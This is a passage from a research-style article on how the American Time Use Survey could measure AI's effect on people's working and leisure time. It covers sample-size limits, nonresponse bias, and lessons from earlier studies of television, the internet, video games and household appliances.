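According to the Bureau, no federal survey yet links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities. The notice gives the purpose of the questions but not their wording, and the Bureau offered copies of the full proposal on request. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the Bureau asked whether the data would be of practical use, whether its methods and assumptions were sound, and how to limit the burden on respondents.

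The comment period closed on September 8. When the notice appeared, the Bureau was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys. An agency normally revises its plan after the first round of comments and submits it to that office, which then accepts comments for another 30 days. The submission is the document to look for, since it usually includes the questionnaire.

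The most important thing to check is whether the questions tie AI use to particular episodes in the diary or only to the person. The notice is consistent with both. The Bureau writes that researchers will be able to see "when, how, and for which tasks people use AI tools" and refers to activity-level detail, which suggests a link to episodes. But it could meet all four aims by asking each respondent a few general questions after the diary and comparing the days of AI users and non-users. The description of the questions as a module fits the second reading slightly better, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has ATUS interviewers read module questions exactly as worded but conduct the diary and its follow-up questions, on matters such as childcare, as a conversation. A module can still refer to episodes, as the one on well-being did.

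If a survey records AI use only for the person, not for each activity, Ruth is an AI user and all 260 minutes of her afternoon's work count as an AI user's work, even if she used the chatbot only for the recipe. An analyst could report that AI users work longer or cook less than non-users. But the two groups also differ in age, education and occupation, and the data would not show whether AI was used in either activity.

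The reference period matters almost as much. The diary covers one day, while many AI surveys ask about the past week or month. Someone who uses AI on two days a week, spread evenly, has a two-in-seven chance of having used it on the diary day. Suppose that AI cuts such people's working time by 14 minutes on the days they use it and has no effect on other days. On average, their diaries would show 14 × 2/7, or 4, fewer minutes of work than those of otherwise identical non-users. Asking about AI use yesterday, the day the diary covers, would let researchers measure the full 14-minute difference.

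A few questions after the diary could address both problems. The interviewer would first ask whether the respondent knowingly used any AI tool yesterday. If so, the interviewer would read back the diary's main entries and ask which of them involved AI and for roughly how many minutes. This would take a few seconds for people who had not used AI. Interviewers already do something similar for secondary childcare. A last question, for everyone, would ask whether an AI system had been working on a task for them while they did other things.

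Even well-designed questions will start late. By January 2027, a majority of American workers will have been using AI for some time, and researchers will have earlier diaries but no earlier AI answers for comparison. Without a further commitment, the AI questions would end in December 2028, leaving two years of answers to study a fast-changing technology and changes that may take a decade. Senator Kelly's office (2026) has outlined a bill that could provide that commitment, the AI DATA Act, which would authorize ATUS and other labor surveys and require data that help assess technological change, including AI.

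## How small a change the surveys can detect

Even if the surveys asked good questions about AI, their sample sizes would limit the changes they could detect. ATUS interviewed about 6,100 people in 2025, and a different 6,100 would have produced a slightly different average day. If measured working time falls, people may have worked less, or the sample may have happened to include more days off. On reasonable assumptions, ATUS can reliably detect a change of about 15 minutes a day in average working time between two years, which is more than twice the time workers say AI saves them.

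### Calculating the minimum detectable change

The calculation starts with how much people's days differ. Ruth worked for much of her Monday, while a retired neighbor would not have worked at all. The standard deviation measures this spread as roughly the typical distance between one person's figure and the average. If 40 percent of people worked 7.5 hours on a given day and the rest didn't work, the average would be 3.0 hours, as in 2025, and the standard deviation would be 220 minutes. Real working days also vary in length, so a standard deviation of 250 minutes is a reasonable assumption.

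The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average of the population. It shrinks as the sample grows:

standard error = standard deviation × √(design effect ÷ number of diaries)

The design effect allows for the ways in which ATUS differs from a simple random sample. One is its heavy sampling of weekends, because weighting those diaries back to their share of the week makes an average less precise. By a standard approximation, the weekend diaries alone produce a design effect of about 1.18. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement B_ATUS (1220-0175)* describes further adjustments for the selection of households and for people who don't respond, so a total of 1.5 is plausible. The standard error for 2025 is then

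250 × √(1.5 ÷ 6,100) ≈ 3.9 minutes

A comparison of two years contains the sampling error of both. If each year has a standard error of 3.9 minutes, the difference between them has one of 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 minutes. At the usual 5 percent threshold, an observed change counts as a finding only if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, which is 10.9 minutes. A true change of exactly 10.9 minutes would pass only half the time, because chance would push the observed figure below the line as often as above it. To pass 80 percent of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that the survey would usually distinguish from chance, is therefore

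(1.96 + 0.84) × 5.5 ≈ 15.5 minutes a day

That is nearly 9 percent of average working time. An analyst who tests all four main outcomes, and so uses the stricter 1.25 percent significance threshold for each, would need a change of about 18.5 minutes.

The 250 minutes and the 1.5 are assumptions that analysts should replace. The quickest way is to find the standard error of one year's estimate and multiply it by four, since 2.8 × √2 is almost 4. This gives the smallest detectable change. Analysts can also calculate the standard error from the survey's individual records, using a file of replicate weights from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (diaries from 2020 need a separate file). They calculate average working time once with the ordinary weights and again with each of 160 alternative sets, which imitate drawing different samples. The more the 160 results vary, the larger the standard error.

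Activities that take up less of the day have lower detection thresholds in minutes, but often higher thresholds as a share of their average time. Socializing and communicating averaged 35 minutes a day in 2025. If its standard deviation is 80 minutes, the minimum detectable change is about 5 minutes, or 14 percent of the average. For the share of people who socialized at all, the threshold is just under 3 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that this share fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2025, a drop large enough for the survey to detect.

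### How large the reported savings are

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming asked American workers who used AI how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without it. The answers implied a saving of 5.4 percent of users' work hours, or 1.4 percent of all work hours, including non-users'. The researchers now publish a quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which puts the saving at 1.62 percent of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16 percent a year later.

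European workers report larger time savings. The Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* describes a European Central Bank survey in 11 euro area countries, where 52 percent of workers used AI in 2026 and the median user saved three hours a week. Only 48.8 percent of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the bank's economists estimate the total saving at about 3.8 percent of working hours.

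The table applies each percentage to the 3.0-hour population average for 2025. The estimates count every saved minute as time no longer spent on paid work. People still spend many of those minutes on paid work, so the estimates overstate the change a diary would show.

| Reported saving | Share of work hours | Minutes a day, averaged over everyone | Diaries needed in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
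| United States, late 2024 | 1.4% | 2.5 | About 230,000 |
| United States, early 2026 | 2.16% | 3.9 | About 97,000 |
| Euro area, 2026 | 3.8% | 6.8 | About 31,000 |

The number of diaries needed rises steeply because halving the detectable change takes four times the sample. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ATUS collected nearly 252,000 diaries between 2003 and 2024. To detect a saving of 2.5 minutes, it would need almost that many in each of the two years being compared.

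Even these numbers make the survey look more sensitive than it is, because they compare no AI savings with the full savings. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the American figure rose by about half a percentage point, or one minute a day. Detecting that change from one year to the next would take about 1.5 million diaries a year.

In the European figures, a saving of three hours a week for 48.8 percent of workers averages about 13 minutes a day per worker. This can't be compared directly with the 15.5-minute threshold, which is for the whole population, including retired people and students. If 3,700 of the 6,100 diaries came from employed people, with the same standard deviation, the threshold for workers would be about 20 minutes, and ATUS would detect a 13-minute fall a little less than half the time. The true average may be somewhat higher than 13 minutes, because the three hours is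 a median, which gives little weight to the small group of workers who reported very large savings.

Looking only at workers makes a change easier to detect, because people without jobs no longer dilute the effect. But it also hides job loss, the most serious form of displacement. Someone who loses a job to AI leaves the group, and the average for the remaining workers might not change at all. Measuring everyone aged 25 to 64 avoids this problem.

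A statistically significant result from a survey this small can also be misleading. If AI shortened the average working day by 2.5 minutes, ATUS would show a significant change about 7 percent of the time, barely more often than if AI had no effect. Because only changes above 10.9 minutes count as significant, any such result would overstate the size of the true effect more than fourfold, and about one in ten would show a longer working day instead of a shorter one. A finding of no significant change is also weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Even if the observed change were zero, the true change could still be a rise or fall of 10 minutes.

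### Pooling years and studying subgroups

Analysts can get a larger sample by combining several years of diaries. The table shows how this changes the threshold, using the same assumptions about working time.

| Comparison | Diaries on each side | Minimum detectable change (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years with five earlier years | 30,500 | 7 |
| Three years with three earlier years | 18,300 | 9 |
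| One year with another | 6,100 | 15.5 |
| One year with another, women only | About 3,050 | 22 |
| One year with another, a group of 1,000 | 1,000 | 38 |

Pooling works best for slow, lasting changes. If AI takes 2 minutes off the average working day in its first year, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, the three-year average shows a fall of only 4 minutes, well below the 9-minute threshold. The analyst also has to wait until the third year's data come out. Adding more years to the "before" side helps only a little because the 2025 sample is still small. Even a comparison of 2025 with every earlier ATUS diary has a threshold of about 11 minutes, and it would mix the effects of AI with those of two decades of other changes.

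Analysts can also fit a straight line through all the annual averages. A steady fall of one minute a year, about as fast as the reported American time savings have been growing, would take around 12 annual surveys to detect with 80 percent probability. This assumes that nothing else, such as a recession, changes working hours.

Subgroups have smaller samples, but the effect in them may be much larger. In the European survey, about 8 percent of workers used AI to write or debug code, and they reported saving almost eight hours a week, or nearly 70 minutes a day. If the same share held in ATUS, about 300 of its diaries would come from such people, and the minimum detectable change for them would be about 70 minutes. ATUS could therefore just about detect the effect if these workers cut their paid work by all the time they saved. But analysts can't tell from diaries kept before AI who would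 later use it to write code, so they would have to use an occupation such as programming instead. That group would include some non-users, which would shrink the average effect.

Detecting a difference in how two groups changed is harder still. Suppose an analyst splits the 3,700 workers into halves with higher and lower AI exposure and asks whether working time fell more in the exposed half. The smallest detectable difference is about 40 minutes, twice the smallest detectable change for all workers together, because the comparison combines the sampling errors of four averages. Such comparisons therefore need many pooled years or an unusually large effect.

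Official tables may omit very small groups because the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds estimates that are based on too few respondents or have too large a standard error. *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* (2025) notes that studies of particular activities or subgroups often need several years of data.

Analysts can gain some precision without collecting more diaries by adjusting for characteristics that predict working time. If age, sex, education and day of the week explained 30 percent of the variation, the threshold would fall from 15.5 to about 13 minutes. Adjusting for employment would explain more of the variation, but it would also remove the effect of job losses, which may be what the analyst is looking for.

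### Errors that a larger sample would not cure

All these thresholds account only for random sampling error. They assume that the people who answer are like the people who don't, and fewer people now answer. ATUS reached a response rate of 69 percent in a 2001 field test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate was 40.1 percent in 2019 and averaged 35.7 percent in 2021–23. If about as many households were eligible in 2024, the 7,700 interviews that year imply a rate of roughly 32 percent.

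ATUS also misses households that refused the Current Population Survey, because it draws its sample from that survey's respondents. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* puts the Current Population Survey's response rate at 64 percent in November 2025. At that rate, if 36 percent of the households then chosen for ATUS respond, the diaries represent less than a quarter of the households originally approached.

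A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't prove it. The size of the bias is

bias = share who do not respond × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

Suppose 64 percent of people do not respond, and they work 10 minutes a day more than otherwise similar people who do. The survey then understates working time by 6.4 minutes. If nonresponse rises to 70 percent and the gap stays at 10 minutes, the bias grows only to 7 minutes, which would hardly affect a study of change. But if the gap also widens to 15 minutes, the bias reaches 10.5 minutes. Working time then appears to fall by about 4 minutes a day, as much as the whole American time saving from AI, even though nobody is working less.

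Most studies of nonresponse in ATUS are reassuring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics summarizes several that found little or no bias in estimates of time use, including one that found similar employment rates among respondents and nonrespondents. But the most recent of these used 2014 data, so none covers the survey at its current response rate. Some exceptions matter for studies of social life. Katharine Abraham and colleagues found that people with weak ties to their communities were less likely to respond, mainly because interviewers could not reach them. A later study found that people who volunteer were more likely to take part, which inflated the estimate of volunteering. If isolated people are also the most likely to spend their evenings with a chatbot, ATUS will tend to miss them.

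Surveys can also lose whole weeks of data. Interviewers made no calls during the federal government shutdown of 2025, so there are no diaries for the 43 days from September 30 to November 11. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* notice, diaries from November 12 to December 30 represent the whole fourth quarter. People whose interviews were due around the shutdown had fewer chances to take part, so their response rate was unusually low. At the average pace for the rest of the year, the lost days would have added only about 800 interviews, so they account for about half of the drop from 7,700 in 2024 to 6,100 in 2025.

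The Bureau says it cannot quantify the effect on its estimates, though time use has historically varied little by season. If people worked 20 fewer minutes a day from mid-November through December, when there are holidays, than in the missing weeks, the 2025 average would be roughly 2 minutes too low, which is close to the 1.4 percent saving. Researchers can check for such an effect by dropping the same 43 days from the other years, reweighting the remaining diaries, and seeing whether the result changes.

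The gap in 2020 was longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026) notes that there are no diaries for March 18 to May 9, when most Americans were advised to stay at home. For 2020, statisticians did not use other days to represent the missing ones, so the year's averages describe about ten months. This complicates any study that needs a baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The last ordinary year before then was 2019, and a comparison with 2019 includes the lasting effects of the pandemic, such as more work at home.

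The shutdown may also affect later diaries. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) finds that households seemed less willing to answer the Current Population Survey afterward. ATUS interviews people two to five months after their household finishes that survey, so some of that reluctance could carry over into the 2026 sample.

### A web diary and a smaller budget

The Bureau of Labor Statistics hopes that online diaries will improve response to the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). NORC's *Evaluating a Web Mode for the American Time Use Survey* describes two tests the research organization ran. In 2022, 45 people completed both a web diary and a telephone diary. In a larger pilot in 2023, NORC collected 790 web diaries from members of its own survey panel and compared them with the 2022 ATUS telephone data.

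Most people managed the web diary without help. Web respondents reported about as many activities as telephone respondents but recorded longer durations and left more time unaccounted for. People using mobile phones reported fewer activities than those on computers. Some respondents left out activities or entered the wrong ones. The panel members may differ from ATUS respondents, so the pilot cannot show how much of the difference came from the web form.

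Switching from telephone interviews to web diaries could easily look like an effect of AI. Suppose half the diaries moved online and the web form recorded 20 more minutes of work a day than an interviewer would. Average working time would appear to rise by 10 minutes. Even randomly splitting a year's ATUS sample of 6,100 between the web and the telephone would measure the effect on working time only to within about 15 minutes either way. Both methods would have to run side by side for several years to protect comparisons with the earlier series.

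Detecting the latest American savings figure would take about 16 times as many diaries as ATUS collected in 2025, and a much larger sample is unlikely in the near future. Two members of the public asked for one, and Woods and Denton (2025), in *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, replied for the Bureau that its budget did not allow it and that it had not yet scheduled a web version. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) estimates that the Bureau had lost 22 percent of its staff since fiscal year 2024. It adds that the president's 2026 budget request would cut the agency's purchasing power by a further 8 percent.

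### When the results arrive

The Bureau published the 2025 results on June 25, 2026, about six months after the last diaries. Because interviews run throughout the year, the average diary was about a year old by then. Other sources can show a fall in working hours sooner and more precisely. The Current Population Survey collects data from about 42,500 households every month, and the Bureau advises against using ATUS to follow current employment trends. ATUS is more useful for finding out what people do with the time they no longer spend working.

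Other countries wait much longer between surveys. *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* describes ATUS as the only annual, nationally representative diary survey in the world. The table gives the two most recent rounds in some large countries.

| Country | Two most recent rounds | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 and 2025 | 1 |
| Japan | 2021 and 2026 | 5 |
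| South Korea | 2019 and 2024 | 5 |
| India | 2019 and 2024 | 5 |
| Canada | 2015 and 2022 | 7 |
| Germany | 2012–13 and 2022 | About 10 |

Germany's latest survey is a good baseline because it took place almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, but the next will come in the early 2030s if the country keeps to its usual interval. Japan's two rounds fall on either side of the release, although the first took place during the pandemic. Japan's survey also covers well over 100,000 people. With the same standard deviation and design effect as in the ATUS example, 100,000 diaries in each round could reveal a change of just under 4 minutes. The true threshold would be somewhat higher because the survey includes several members of each household, whose days tend to be alike.

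The United States therefore has frequent but imprecise estimates, while Japan has precise ones every five years. Neither country's survey would detect a small change quickly. If the planned AI questions start in January 2027 and the Bureau keeps to its usual schedule, the first results will appear around June 2028, and analysts who want to pool both years of answers will have to wait until mid-2029.

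## What diaries showed about television, the internet and video games

Researchers have used time diaries to study three earlier technologies that compete for people's free time. Television was associated with differences in time use so large that even a small survey could detect them. The shifts linked to the internet and video games were smaller, and researchers still disagree about how these technologies affected socializing and paid work.

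### Television owners and non-owners

When Alexander Szalai's multinational project collected its diaries in the mid-1960s, television ownership ranged from 28 percent in Bulgaria to 95 percent in the United States, so his team could compare owners with non-owners. Owners watched for about an hour and a half a day, whether their programs were capitalist or socialist and whether stations broadcast all day or only in the evening.

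The leading theory of what people gave up for television was functional equivalence, the idea that a new medium displaces activities that serve the same need. Under this theory, television would take time from radio, films and light fiction, which also entertain people at the end of the day, but not from sleep or laundry. Studies in the 1950s found the expected losses, but most covered little besides media use, so they could hardly have found any others.

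In Szalai's diaries, which covered the whole day, television owners spent about 60 percent less time than non-owners listening to the radio, 53 percent less at the cinema and 30 percent less reading books and magazines. Those differences came to about 21 minutes a day, less than a quarter of the time owners spent watching television. Owners also spent about 21 minutes less on social life outside the household, including travel, although they had somewhat more social contact at home. The largest difference, about 34 minutes, was in activities unrelated to entertainment, such as sleep, grooming, gardening and laundry.

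Functional equivalence therefore predicted which media would lose time, but it did not account for most of the time television displaced. An analyst who had tracked only radio and cinema would have concluded that television displaced very little.

The theory also doesn't predict when displacement will happen. In 1965, people with television sets read newspapers about as much as people without them, perhaps because early television offered more entertainment than news. Newspaper reading in the United States fell steeply over the following decades, after television news became more prominent. If television caused that decline, one of its largest effects came well after almost every American home had a set.

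### Why the comparison can mislead

Owners may have differed from non-owners before they bought a television. Suppose half the population are homebodies, who visit friends for 20 minutes a day, and the other half are sociable people, who visit for 60. Television doesn't change either group's habits, but 80 percent of the homebodies buy a set and only 40 percent of the sociable people do. Owners then average 33 minutes of visiting and non-owners 50, but television didn't cause the 17-minute gap.

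Szalai's team adjusted for education, age and other characteristics, and the pattern held in each of the 12 countries. Income or city life is therefore a less likely explanation, but a preference for staying at home might still explain the pattern, because no survey of the time recorded who had one.

Comparing owners with non-owners can also understate television's effect. If Ruth has no television but her neighbors stay in to watch theirs, she has fewer people to visit. She socializes less, as they do, so the gap between owners and non-owners stays small.

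A study of a whole community before and after television arrives avoids both problems. In 1973, as the cartoonist Stuart McMillen recounts in *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, researchers reached the last major town in North America without television reception just before broadcasts began. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied the town, which they called Notel, and two similar Canadian towns that already had television, then returned two years later. The other towns helped them rule out changes that affected the whole region. Participation in community activities fell in Notel after television arrived.

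The study covered only one town and measured participation in activities instead of collecting full-day diaries, so it cannot confirm the lost sleep. According to the economist Benjamin Olken, it was still the only causal evidence the political scientist Robert Putnam could cite when he argued in 2000 that television weakened American community life. Olken later studied more than 600 villages in Java, where reception varied from place to place. Each extra channel a village could receive was associated with about 7 percent fewer social groups, or about a dozen fewer in the typical village, which had 179.

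### Sixty years of viewing

Americans aged 18 to 64 watched television as a primary activity for about 10 hours a week in 1965 and 15 hours in 1975, a rise that researchers have linked to color sets. Viewing then grew slowly, to about 16 hours in 2005. In 2025, people aged 15 and over watched for 2.6 hours a day, or about 18 hours a week, which was half of all their leisure time according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure includes retired people and streamed video, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

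The increase in television viewing between 1965 and 1975 matched the growth in Americans' total free time, about five hours a week. Television may have filled the extra hours without displacing anything people already did in their free time. Without television, people might have spent those hours reading or seeing friends. Diaries cannot record growth that did not happen, and the definition of displacement used here excludes it.

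### What people do less of when they are online

Early evidence suggested that the internet was displacing other activities, as television had. In 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that going online was associated with less social contact, and a national survey by Norman Nie and Lutz Erbring found something similar in 2000. But Kraut's 2002 follow-up no longer showed the harm, and a British study by Jonathan Gershuny, which collected week-long diaries from the same people a year apart, found little sign of displacement.

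*What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?* (Wallsten, 2015) gives the most detailed American estimates, based on about 124,000 ATUS diaries from 2003 to 2011. Wallsten measured time online as "computer use for leisure", which includes social media and general browsing but excludes email, games and streamed video. For each major type of activity, he estimated how much less time people spent on it for every extra minute of computer leisure that day, after adjusting for factors such as age, income, education, occupation and the day of the week. The table multiplies the main results by 60 to show minutes per extra hour of computer leisure.

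| Activity | Change associated with an extra hour online |
|---|---|
| All other leisure | 18 minutes less |
| of which television and films | 7 minutes less |
| of which socializing in person | 3 minutes less |
| Work | 16 minutes less |
| Sleep and other personal care | 7 minutes less |
| Travel | 6 minutes less |
| Household activities | 4 minutes less |
| Education | 3 minutes less |

Smaller categories, such as sports and caring for others, account for the rest. Because the length of a day is fixed, an extra hour online must take exactly 60 minutes from other activities, but Wallsten's estimates for all categories add up to about 63. The travel figure is probably too high, since the separate estimates for men and women are both under 4 minutes.

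These are correlations, as Wallsten stresses. Someone may go online because they cannot sleep. The figure for work is especially doubtful. Suppose a nurse with irregular shifts spends 10 minutes online on days she works eight hours and 40 minutes online on her days off. In her diaries, 30 extra minutes online would coincide with 480 fewer minutes of work, although she would have had the same days off without the internet. Adjusting for the day of the week does not solve this, because her days off can fall on any day.

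The survey also captured only part of what people did online. Forman's *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"* (2015) notes that Wallsten's measure averages 13 minutes a day, while an estimate based on Nielsen audience data put home internet use at 13.8 hours a week, or nearly two hours a day. Email and streamed video may displace different activities than social media does. The measure also misses browsing done while watching television if people named television as their main activity.

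Researchers disagree less than it first appears about whether internet use reduces face-to-face contact. Wallsten notes that John Robinson compared internet users with non-users in ATUS diaries from 2003 to 2007 and found no particular effect on other activities. Wallsten's own estimate for socializing is statistically significant but small. People who went online for leisure spent about 100 minutes online that day, which would imply roughly 5 fewer minutes of socializing in person. The average across the whole population was 13 minutes online, which would imply a reduction of less than one minute. An annual survey could not detect a fall that small, so a flat trend in socializing would be consistent with either view.

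Total social time can also hide a change in whom people see. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior, people who spent more time online visited relatives less often but friends more often. The effect of internet use may also depend on its purpose. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who weaved my behavior cocoon?*, analyzed British time use data from 2016 to 2020 and found that using digital media for work tended to displace other activities, while using digital media for leisure tended to go with more of those activities. A single estimate for all internet use would average these opposite patterns together, and a single estimate for AI could do the same.

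### Video games and young men's working hours

*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to draw a causal claim from diaries. It compared ATUS diaries from 2004–07 with those from 2014–17, leaving out full-time students under 25. Weekly hours for American men aged 21 to 30 changed as follows.

| Activity | 2004–07 | 2014–17 | Change | Standard error of the change |
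|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| All leisure | 61.1 | 63.4 | +2.3 | 0.9 |
| Recreational computing | 3.3 | 6.1 | +2.7 | 0.4 |
| of which video games | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.8 | 0.3 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 | −1.6 | 0.5 |

The share of young men who used a computer for fun on the diary day rose from 23 to 30 percent. Higher participation accounts for a little over two-fifths of the increase in their average time, and longer use among those who took part accounts for the rest, based on the split described earlier.

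The figures fit two opposite explanations. Young men may have lost work for other reasons, such as the Great Recession, and filled the extra time with games. Or the games may have become so good that some men chose to work less. To distinguish between these explanations, Aguiar and colleagues needed to know how much more young men would have played if they had gained free time but the games had stayed the same.

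They estimated this with "leisure Engel curves", which show how time spent on one activity changes as total leisure changes. They sorted young men into groups by education, industry, region and period. Some groups gained much more leisure than others, largely because the recession hit some industries and states harder. When a group's total leisure rose by 1 percent, its recreational computing rose by about 2.5 percent, which makes computing a "leisure luxury". Sleeping, eating and personal care rose by only 0.76 percent, and socializing by 0.46 percent.

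The percentages are log changes, which economists often use, so the rise in computing from 3.3 to 6.1 hours appears as 60 percent, although the ordinary percentage increase is about 85.

1. Sleep, eating and personal care rose by 6.7 percent. Aguiar and colleagues assume that these activities did not become more enjoyable, so the rise shows how far extra free time alone would have increased them. Computing responds about 3.3 times as strongly (2.48 ÷ 0.76), so extra free time should have raised it by 22 percent. They attribute the remaining 38 percent to better technology.
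2. Computing made up 7.8 percent of young men's leisure, so the improvement raised the value of an extra hour of free time by 7.8 percent × 38 percent ÷ 1.19, or about 2.5 percent. The 1.19 is their estimate of how strongly people's leisure responds to the value of their time.
3. More valuable free time discourages work in the same way as a pay cut. Earlier research suggests that a 1 percent pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86 percent, so a 2.5 percent change reduces them by about 2.2 percent.

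The method attributes about 50 minutes a week of the fall in young men's working hours to better games. That is nearly half of the fall, and almost three-quarters of the difference between their decline and that of older men. The method attributes none of the decline to better games for men aged 31 to 55, who spent no more time on recreational computing than before.

### How well the estimate holds up

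The estimate is imprecise even if every assumption is right. Its standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a very small effect to a fall of about 4 percent. Other plausible values for how people trade work against leisure put the central estimate between 1.5 and 5.2 percent. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) gave a range of 1.5 to 3.0 percent in an earlier working paper with the same title.

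Kimbrough (2019) uses the same survey in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* to argue that games had little to do with the decline in work. Young men watched less television as they played more, so their total screen time did not rise. The increase in gaming was concentrated among men living with their parents, who went from about two hours a week to more than six. Kimbrough suggests that gaming became more acceptable for men in their twenties, particularly those without jobs.

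Aguiar and colleagues tested whether games replaced television. On days with major televised sports, such as the Olympics or playoff games, people watched about 11 more minutes of television but spent no less time on computers. This is good evidence that the two are not close substitutes from day to day, although habits could still shift from one to the other over years.

Changing social norms are harder to rule out. The model treats any general shift in taste toward gaming as an improvement in technology, because both make people play more with the same amount of free time. If gaming lost its stigma and became more attractive to everyone, the calculation would still work, though the cause would be different. But if only men who were already out of work felt freer to play, the extra gaming would explain little about why they had stopped working.

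Kimbrough's most direct test uses the two to five months between a household's last Current Population Survey interview and its ATUS interview. Men who left a job in that time averaged between 4.1 and 5.5 hours of gaming a week, compared with 3.0 hours for employed men and 10.4 for men who had been out of the labor force for longer. If they had left work to play games, one would expect them to have played much more than this. The result is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, but few men in the survey had just left a job, and the difference from employed men was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

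Another critique, the Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work*, points out that young men without jobs played video games for 2.5 more hours a week but cut their total leisure by 4.8 hours, while spending 4.7 more hours on education and looking for work. The economist Dean Baker notes that employment fell even more sharply among less-educated women. Young women's gaming had risen by less than half an hour a week, so something other than games must explain most of the decline in their employment, and it may have affected men too. Abraham and Kearney's 2018 review of possible causes, *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio*, lists leisure technology among those for which the evidence was not yet conclusive.

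The rise in gaming is well established. An effect on work is plausible, but the estimate of that effect depends on a model whose main assumptions cannot be tested with diary data.

### Would today's survey have noticed?

The table compares these shifts with what ATUS could detect at its 2025 sample size. It assumes standard deviations of 170 minutes for television and 90 minutes for games and computer use. It also assumes that ATUS now interviews about half as many young men as in the years Aguiar and colleagues studied.

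| Shift | Minutes a day | Could ATUS detect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| US television viewing, ages 18 to 64, 1965 to 1975 | +43 | Yes, after about three years of steady growth |
| Games and leisure computer use, everyone, 2015 to 2025 | +12 | Yes, after about five years |
| Young men's recreational computing, 2004–07 to 2014–17 | +23 | Yes, with four years pooled on each side |
| Young men's paid work, same years | −15 | No, because the threshold is about 34 minutes even with pooling |
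| Socializing, if Wallsten's estimate is causal | −0.7 | No |

In both the internet and video game studies, the new activity was much easier to detect than its effects on other activities, because the extra screen time falls into one or two categories while the time it replaces is spread over many. Even though ATUS samples were larger then, the fall in young men's working hours in the diaries was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Aguiar and colleagues could be confident that hours had fallen because the much larger Current Population Survey also showed a fall, of 2.7 hours a week.

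The results also came late. Online gaming took off between 2004 and 2006, and Kimbrough's figures show that the increase in gaming among young men who were students or out of work had leveled off by about 2010. The first version of the study by Aguiar and colleagues appeared in 2017. A similar delay with AI would put the first serious estimates of its effect on working hours in the mid-2030s.

AI use will often be harder to see in diaries than television or games were, because so much of it happens in the background. In Szalai's diaries, television owners and non-owners differed even more in how much they listened to the radio as a secondary activity than as a primary one. ATUS would have missed the difference in secondary listening.

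Researchers studying AI have a baseline that those who studied television lacked. The first national American diary survey took place in 1965, when 95 percent of respondents already had a set, so no national diaries show how Americans spent their evenings before television. The ATUS diaries began almost 20 years before the release of ChatGPT.

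## What diaries showed about household appliances

Household appliances are a closer parallel to AI than television or video games, because they do work that people would otherwise do themselves. They are also the best-known labor-saving technology that did not cut measured housework time as people expected. In *Scientific American* in 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek compared half a century of American time diaries. Full-time housewives spent a little over 50 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators had spread to most homes in between.

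The sociologist Allison Daminger recounts in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that women with paid jobs did less housework than their predecessors. But household appliances seemed to have saved no time for housewives, which was puzzling because housewives had the most to gain from them.

### Why housewives' hours did not fall

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the most influential explanation in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* and later in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in *Invention & Technology*. She agrees that the machines removed a great deal of drudgery, but housewives lost much of their help as the machines spread. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, which left one servant for every 17 households instead of one for every 11. In better-off homes, the housewife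 now vacuumed the carpets that a maid used to sweep. Many families, including some very poor ones, had also paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and went back to doing the washing themselves once they owned a machine.

A study of housewives' diaries counts the hours of housework they took on but misses the hours of work that maids and laundresses lost. Suppose a laundress spent six hours a week on a family's washing, and the housewife then took it over and did it in three with a machine. The total time spent on the family's laundry would halve, but the housewife's diary would show three more hours of work.

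Families also came to expect cleaner homes and clothes. Housewives began to change both sheets every week instead of one, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. People had once beaten their rugs twice a year, but now they vacuumed them every week, and in some homes every day.

The car added to housework. As more women learned to drive, grocers stopped delivering and doctors stopped visiting, while children who used to walk to school needed a lift. Cowan quotes a 1974 estimate that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. In total housework time, that increase of about six hours could offset a substantial saving in the kitchen and laundry.

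### Averages for different groups

Vanek's puzzle concerns housewives, and the answer changes when the average includes other people. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated the hours of household production for the whole population. She explains in NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* that most of the early studies covered only one segment of the population, so she had to establish whom each one described before combining them. The table compares her results with Vanek's.

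| Whose time | Period | Change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
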